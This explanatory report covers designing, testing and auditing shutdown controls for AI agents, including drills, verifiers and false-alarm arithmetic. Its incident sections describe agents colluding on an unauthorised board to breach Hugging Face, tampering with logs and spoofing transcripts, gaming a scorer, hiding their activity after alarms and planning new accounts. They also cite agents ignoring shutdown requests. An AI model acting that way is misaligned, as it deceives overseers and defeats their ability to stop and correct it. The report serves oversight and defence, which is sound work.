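- *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide halt.
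- *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined limits on single stocks from 2000 to 2011 and found the opposite of a magnet effect.

The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the halt's design. The thresholds were also low and close together in the first American halts, in October 1997. Trading stopped after a fall of about 4.5%, and when it resumed, the market soon fell to the second threshold and closed for the day. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission later concluded that the thresholds had to rise significantly.

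AI agents could respond similarly to an approaching limit. In the ShutdownMod tests, Kimi K3 hurried to apply a fix after a warning that its budget was running out. Staff might also rush payments through if they expect the agent to go offline at noon. A limit that gradually slows the agent gives them less reason to hurry than one that cuts it off.

The American halts also show the value of planning the restart. Exchanges reopened each stock through an auction, and every S&P 500 stock was trading or had a quoted price within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. As a compensating action, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures manually about a minute late, and it did not cancel the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in that time.

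### A hundred false stops for each real one

A detector for rare harm mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a payments company runs its agent 10,000 times a day and one run is harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it stops 0.99 harmful runs and 99.99 harmless ones, or about 101 false stops for each true one.

Catching more of the harmful runs would barely change this ratio, because there are so few of them. The company has to reduce the false-alarm rate:

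| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False stops a day | False stops for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 |

With the original detector, an employee who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 99% of the time. If staff investigate only one alarm in five, the company catches about 20% of harmful runs. A less sensitive detector that catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would protect the company better, if staff check all of its roughly 11 alarms a day.

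The security company Check Point also warns that users bypass mechanisms that interrupt work too readily, according to ETN, a Finnish technology publication.

### Slowing, restricting, pausing and stopping

An alarm that is usually false can still justify a cheap response. With about 100 false alarms for each real one, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than about 100 times the cost of responding to a false alarm. If holding a payment for an hour costs $5, holding every flagged payment makes sense when a harmful one would cost more than about $500. If shutting down the whole system costs $2,000, the harm prevented would have to exceed about $200,000.

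The payments company could therefore use four levels of response:

| Response | What happens | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Flagged payments wait an hour | One weak sign, such as an unusual amount |
| Restrict | The agent can pay only established accounts | Several weak signs within an hour |
| Pause | The run stops and a clerk examines it | A second check, using different evidence, also objects |
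| Stop | The company cancels all the agent's logins | The bank's log shows a payment that nobody approved |

Suppose the second check catches 90% of the harmful runs it reviews, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. The company would then pause about five harmless runs a day instead of 100. The two checks together would catch only 89% of harmful runs, so a clerk should still look at the payments on hold.

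The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider a similar range of measures. The main weakness is that escalating through the levels takes time, so the system has to block immediately any single action that can cause serious and permanent harm. An attacker who knows what triggers each level can also try to stay at the lowest one.

Check Point recommends an immediate automatic stop if an outsider has hijacked an agent. For overreach, which it considers much more common, it prefers to block the dangerous action and suggest a safe alternative. In its own experiments, suggesting alternatives prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. Check Point sells security products and ran these tests in a research setting, so independent tests would be more convincing.

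### Whether companies can still do without the AI

Some critics argue that organisations now depend too heavily on AI for anyone to shut it down abruptly. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built on a model could stop overnight if the model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so shutting down one model could interrupt work at thousands of companies at once, much as the blackout stopped Waymo's cars.

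Companies may also be unable to return to their old way of working. Esteban Sancho of the software company Globant, as reported by Okoone, says companies often dropped their older tools because of cost or complexity. He advises building a fallback along with the agent.

Guccione and Barlet similarly recommend that companies list where they use AI, prepare fallbacks for their most important processes, and avoid depending on a single provider. This advice is persuasive because a model can also become unavailable through a technical fault or a cancelled contract. Dependence makes a sudden shutdown more disruptive, but a company that gives up its off switch for that reason will still be unprepared for an outage.

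A second AI model is the quickest replacement, and it works well if the first provider is offline. It is a poor choice if a forged invoice fooled the first model, since different models make many of the same errors. The simple program that pays only rent and electricity can keep running, but people have to handle the other bills.

Those people need to keep their skills and access. Smith notes that a US transport advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners study how a loss of skill or labour would affect evacuations and other emergencies. At the invoice company, two clerks could pay one batch a month without the agent. This would keep them in practice and reveal any expired passwords before an emergency.

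The company also has to know how long its fallback can last. If the agent handles 400 invoices a day and the two clerks can manage 120, the backlog grows by 280 a day, so the clerks should start with invoices from suppliers who would otherwise stop deliveries. An audit before the restart might take five working days, by which time the backlog would reach 1,400. If the company cannot tolerate that, it needs more trained staff or a faster audit before it gives the agent the job.

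## Testing the controls and what incidents show about them

The clerks who pay one batch a month by hand test the company's fallback. The controls on the agent also need testing, because they can stop working long before anyone needs them, as Knight Capital's disconnected counter did.

### Testing each control alone

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. The invoice company can do this in a copy of its system with a test bank account. It should test one control at a time, because one control can hide another's failure. Suppose a tester uses the reader's login to order a payment of $50,000, and the $10,000 limit blocks it. The test doesn't show whether the bank refuses orders from the reader. The tester should have ordered $5 instead, because the limit wouldn't block a payment that small.

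| Control | Injected fault | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Functional decomposition | Order a $5 payment with the reader's login | The bank refuses, and its log names the reader |
| Redundancy | Stop the checker in the middle of a batch | The payer sends nothing until the checker returns |
| Timeout and lease | Freeze the agent at 10:08 and release it at 10:12 | The bank refuses every order after 10:10 |
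| Rotation | Write a marked sentence in the agent's notes before the nightly reset | The new instance cannot find the sentence |
| Stop condition | Cut off the bank's log | A program blocks payments and pages the finance manager |
| Forced shutdown | Run an agent that ignores every message | The bank refuses its next order within the time allowed |

In the last test, an ordinary script that ignores every stop message can stand in for the agent, because a real model might recognise the test and comply.

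Switching off some controls to test others is itself risky, so Lu recommends nested boundaries, in which testers may relax safeguards inside a sandbox while an outer boundary stays in force. At the invoice company, the test copy should hold no real logins, and a separate network rule should keep it from reaching the real bank.

Three American agencies now recommend tests of this kind. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but to use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. ("SI" stands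 for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.) The practices also call for shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, as in the test with the missing bank log.

### Timing the stop on a busy day

A shutdown that is fast enough when the system is quiet may be too slow when it is busy, such as at the end of the month. Suppose the company's cloud provider accepts five commands a second from each customer. On a quiet day, the shutdown controller can cancel 200 tasks in 40 seconds. If the agents are sending four commands a second, the controller can send only one, and canceling 200 tasks takes 200 seconds.

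The company should therefore trigger the stop when the system is busiest, record the detection, decision, action and settling times separately, and compare the slowest total with the time to harm. Some drills should fall on a weekend or during lunch, because staff who expect a drill answer the alert faster than usual.

An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, mentions several chief information security officers who tested a kill switch and found that some AI services did not stop at once. They needed a series of isolation steps to be confident that a service had stopped. This evidence is anecdotal, but any company can run the same test on its own services.

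The security training organisation SANS suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the company last actually did so. A written procedure may omit a login added last month. Carrying out the procedure is more likely to reveal the omission than reviewing it on paper, because something will still be using the old login.

### The stand-down drill

Agents may also behave differently in a group. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and lost access to its systems. The organisation would have to run the drill while the agents are working as a team, and the agents would have no access to real systems until they pass.

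The invoice company could run the drill like this:

1. Ten copies of the agent work through test invoices. One has handed a task to another, and one has scheduled a report for later that day.
2. A script plays an eleventh agent, which ignores stop messages and picks up any work the others leave unfinished.
3. Someone outside the team triggers the stop without warning.
4. Staff record the last action that reached the test bank, the mailbox and the network.

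The second step matters because one agent can mistake another's stop for a crash. It might then take over the stopped agent's unpaid invoices, as a good colleague would, and testing a single agent would not reveal this behavior.

Numbers alone also make a group harder to stop by request. If each of *n* agents ignores a stop request with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one carries on is

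**1 − (1 − q)^n**

GPT-5.6 Sol's non-compliance rate on command-line tasks in ShutdownMod was 0.3%. At that rate, the chance that at least one agent does not comply is about 3% in a group of ten, 26% in a group of 100 and 97% in a group of 1,200. These figures assume that agents decide independently. Agents that communicate will not, so the true chance could be higher or lower. The calculation still shows why a large group needs a forced shutdown even if each agent almost always complies.

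Homeland Security Newswire describes the drill as a requirement that buyers could set, and gives no results from anyone who has run it.

### Checking that nothing remains

After the stop, a program separate from the shutdown controller, which Lu calls an *independent verifier*, has to confirm that the stop worked. If the controller missed a task because its list was incomplete, checking the same list will not reveal the mistake. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records.

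| What may remain | How the verifier can look for it | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | List the programs on every machine the agent could reach | A machine that nobody has listed |
| Scheduled tasks | Read the schedules kept by the machines, the cloud service and the bank | A task that waits for an event, such as a certain email |
| Valid credentials | Try each cancelled login with a harmless request | A login that the agent created or copied |

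Trying a login is a more reliable way to confirm that it has been cancelled than reading a status screen. The verifier could use the payer's old login to request the account balance from the bank, and count the test as passed only if the bank refuses.

The check depends on an existing inventory. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises listing an agent's keys, service accounts and delegated tokens before any incident. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

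The company can also test the verifier by having an employee hide ten harmless leftovers, such as a sleeping program or a login that still works, and count how many the verifier finds. If it finds eight, its report that nothing remains deserves limited trust, particularly since an agent may hide things better than an employee.

Lu points out that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered, and that staff have to repeat it when the configuration changes. In a real emergency, the stop comes before the check.

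### Why an unused switch decays

A kill switch can stop working without visible signs. The bank may change its login system, a certificate may expire, or an engineer may move the payer to a machine the shutdown program cannot reach. Payments continue as before, so nobody discovers the fault until a drill or an emergency.

Suppose such hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and each test finds and repairs any fault. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the switch has failed is about λ*t*. This chance grows from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is the interval between tests. If the emergency comes at a random moment, the average chance that the switch does not work is therefore

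**λT ÷ 2**

For a switch that develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 a year:

| Interval between tests | Average chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 6 months | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 1.3% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a full drill every six months for the manual procedures that replace a failed agent, and a quarterly walkthrough in which staff review the steps without carrying them out. Staff can find an outdated phone number in a walkthrough, but they will not discover that the bank no longer accepts the cancellation command, because they never send it. For the kill switch, only a full drill restarts the elapsed time in the formula.

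The formula is optimistic partly because it assumes that a test can find every fault. If the drill never exercises a fifth of the possible faults, those faults build up at 0.02 a year from installation. After five years there is about a 10% chance that one is present, however often the company runs the drill. Varying the drill to cover more kinds of fault would help more than running the same drill more often.

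It also assumes a constant rate, but most faults in these examples follow a change. Suppose the company changes its system twice a month and each change has a 1% chance of breaking the switch. The fault rate is then 0.24 a year, and with yearly tests the chance that the switch fails when needed averages about 12%. A test after every change would find nearly all of these faults before the next working day.

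### A record that would convince an outsider

An insurer or a regulator has to judge the switch from the company's records, and a run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it appears. A switch that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 12 drills in a row, so a perfect year of monthly drills cannot rule out a failure rate of one in five with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. The company can get that many by running automated drills in the copy of its system, and use the monthly live drill to check that the copy is realistic.

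For each drill, the record should contain the model and software versions, the fault the tester injected, the four times, and the verifier's findings, including anything unresolved. It should include failed drills too, because an outsider who sees only passes cannot tell whether the switch is good or the tests were easy.

The raw data should come from the systems that received the agent's actions, such as the bank. Under the American practices, logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices also include human verification of the key facts and cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation. Good records are particularly important for AI because the same model may act differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident,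 as participants in NIST's workshop noted.

An outside examiner should ideally choose some of the faults and when the stop happens. Carlucci and colleagues sort each safety requirement of an AI company into "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown", and treat each unknown as something the company should disclose. The same labels would suit a drill record, where an untested control belongs under "unknown".

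### Testing the layers together

Once each control works alone, the company has to find out how much they achieve together. If three layers each miss one bad payment in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss one in 1,000. Now suppose that one shared weakness defeats all three in 2% of cases. For example, they might all rely on the same supplier table, which someone has altered. In the other 98%, each layer still misses one in ten independently. The combined miss rate is then

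**0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021**

or about 1 in 48. Nearly all the misses come from the shared weakness, which determines what is worth improving:

| Change to the three layers | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 48 |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness | 1 in 50 |
| Halve each layer's own miss rate | 1 in 50 |
| Halve the shared weakness | 1 in 91 |

To measure this, the company should run every test payment through all three layers, even after one objects. If the test stops at the first layer's refusal, the company can't learn whether the other layers would have caught the payment. Out of 300 bad test payments, independent layers would together miss 0.3 on average, compared with about six for layers with the shared weakness. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to expose a common-cause failure of this size, if they include the conditions that trigger it.

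### The breach of Hugging Face

The main sources on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation with the research organisation Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use a shared software service to communicate with one another |
| Early July | Agents compromise the same service and cause an outage |
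| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The separation between agents failed first. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of METR's findings. The agents had in effect formed one large group, so their test runs were not independent. Isolation tests therefore have to check for contact between agents as well as with the internet. For example, a tester can give one agent a harmless, distinctive phrase and search for it in the other agents' records.

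Detection took much longer than the attack. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outage in early July was an obvious time to stop and investigate. OpenAI then discovered the source of the attack nine days after it began. Even if OpenAI could have shut the agents down within a minute of deciding to, the total delay would still have been nine days.

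The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. Its defences ended the attack a week before OpenAI, the operator, knew about it. The incident is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's shutdown would have worked, because nobody used it in time.

The attack happened mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At 30 seconds per event, one person would need about 140 hours to read them all, so human review could not have kept up without automatic filtering.

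Investigators could not assume that the agents' records were accurate either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents spent days trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A verifier that relied on transcripts would have accepted some false ones.

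METR's investigation was only partly independent. The investigators were not paid for their six days of work at OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which period counted as part of the incident. Some of the findings embarrass the company, which makes it less likely that OpenAI shaped the report to its advantage.

### Whether the model or the company failed

The UN's scientific panel of 40 AI experts devoted its first brief to the breach. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. The panel concludes that several layers of safeguards need to work together. OpenAI already had defences of each kind, so the breach also shows that having several layers is not enough.

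In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the breach mainly as a fault in the models' goals, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They fear this turns a question of liability into a technical puzzle. The panel partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but the panel's deeper concern is that training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

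Under either explanation, a designer would first separate the agents properly, restrict their credentials and respond to warnings. The explanations differ on whether those repairs will hold against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. The breach cannot settle this, because the agents never faced a system with these basic protections in place. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, makes the similarly limited claim that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones.

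### Other tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

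Here the boundary was missing from the start, so the models did not have to bypass it. A script that tries to open a public web page from the test machine, and cancels the run if the page loads, would have revealed the connection in seconds. The script should run before every evaluation, because settings can change between evaluations.

Britain's AISI also found harmful activity in its own tests, including the attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Most cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple involved GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that after alarms were raised, agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless. They also shared accounts with other agents and considered creating new ones to continue their work. Cancelling known logins would not have stopped an agent with a new account, so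 a shutdown also has to block account creation.

All of these agents were working under unusual conditions. OpenAI described its agents as research systems with reduced safeguards. AISI had disabled the protections against misuse and left the agents' internet access unrestricted, and it stressed that ordinary users would not see the same behaviour. Evaluators relax safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the results show how it behaves with few controls. They do not predict how often a well-restricted invoice agent would misbehave.

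### Failures without a count of successes

Public incidents show how controls can fail, but not how often they work. An incident enters the public record because a control failed, whereas there is usually nothing to report when a network rule blocks an agent.

A TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. His own tally is over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Thirty incidents would be a rate of about 1 in 330 if they came from 10,000 runs, but 1 in 330,000 if they came from ten million. Nobody can tell which rate is closer without knowing the number of runs and how many attempts the controls blocked.

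Some incidents also surface late. According to the same article, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm an incident from May. The Philadelphia delay was in detection and the Australian delay was in notification, so they reflect different weaknesses. Because of such delays, a count of incidents made today will probably rise.

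Two proposals would improve the evidence. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. Under the American practices, operators should keep a record of rejected actions and tool calls when they investigate an incident, and report *near-misses*, events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable risk of doing so. If companies also kept records of rejected actions from ordinary runs, they could calculate how often each control was needed and how often it worked.

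### What official guidance adds

Under the American practices, operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and should place *canaries* in the environment. A canary is a decoy, such as a login that no legitimate task uses, so any attempt to use it is a sign that an agent has left its bounds. Once an incident begins, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed. Pausing similar agents would have been sensible at OpenAI in early July, when the agents involved were in contact with many others.

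Before restarting the system, operators should rebuild it from verified copies and confirm that its monitors, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A replay is a good test of the particular repair, but an agent might act differently next time, so testers should also vary the recorded actions.

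The practices define an incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the operator's controls. They count actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed, so these fall outside the definition. The distinction matters little to the invoice company, because a forged invoice and an overreaching agent can both send money to the wrong account, and the same drill tests the response to each. TechRadar's author also objects that the practices list the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omit identities and access tokens. His company sells security products, but the objection seems fair, because the bank's record of each login is the best evidence that a cancelled login has stopped working.

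Other governments give similar advice. The chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC responded to the incidents by calling for real-time oversight and response plans, and warned that detection after the fact will not be enough. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends overlapping layers of control, isolation between systems and regular adversarial tests. It has issued separate advice on securing AI testing environments, which Lu cites alongside the American practices.

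Australia may go furthest in making such measures compulsory. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government also published 18 recommendations that day from a review of how OpenAI's agents had entered a government health website. The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover.

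ASD also recommends deploying agents in stages and giving them more freedom only as assurance improves. The invoice company could start its agent with a cap of five payments per batch and raise it to 20 after the agent, the stop and the verifier have passed their drills. The company would return the cap to five if it adopted a new model or a drill failed.
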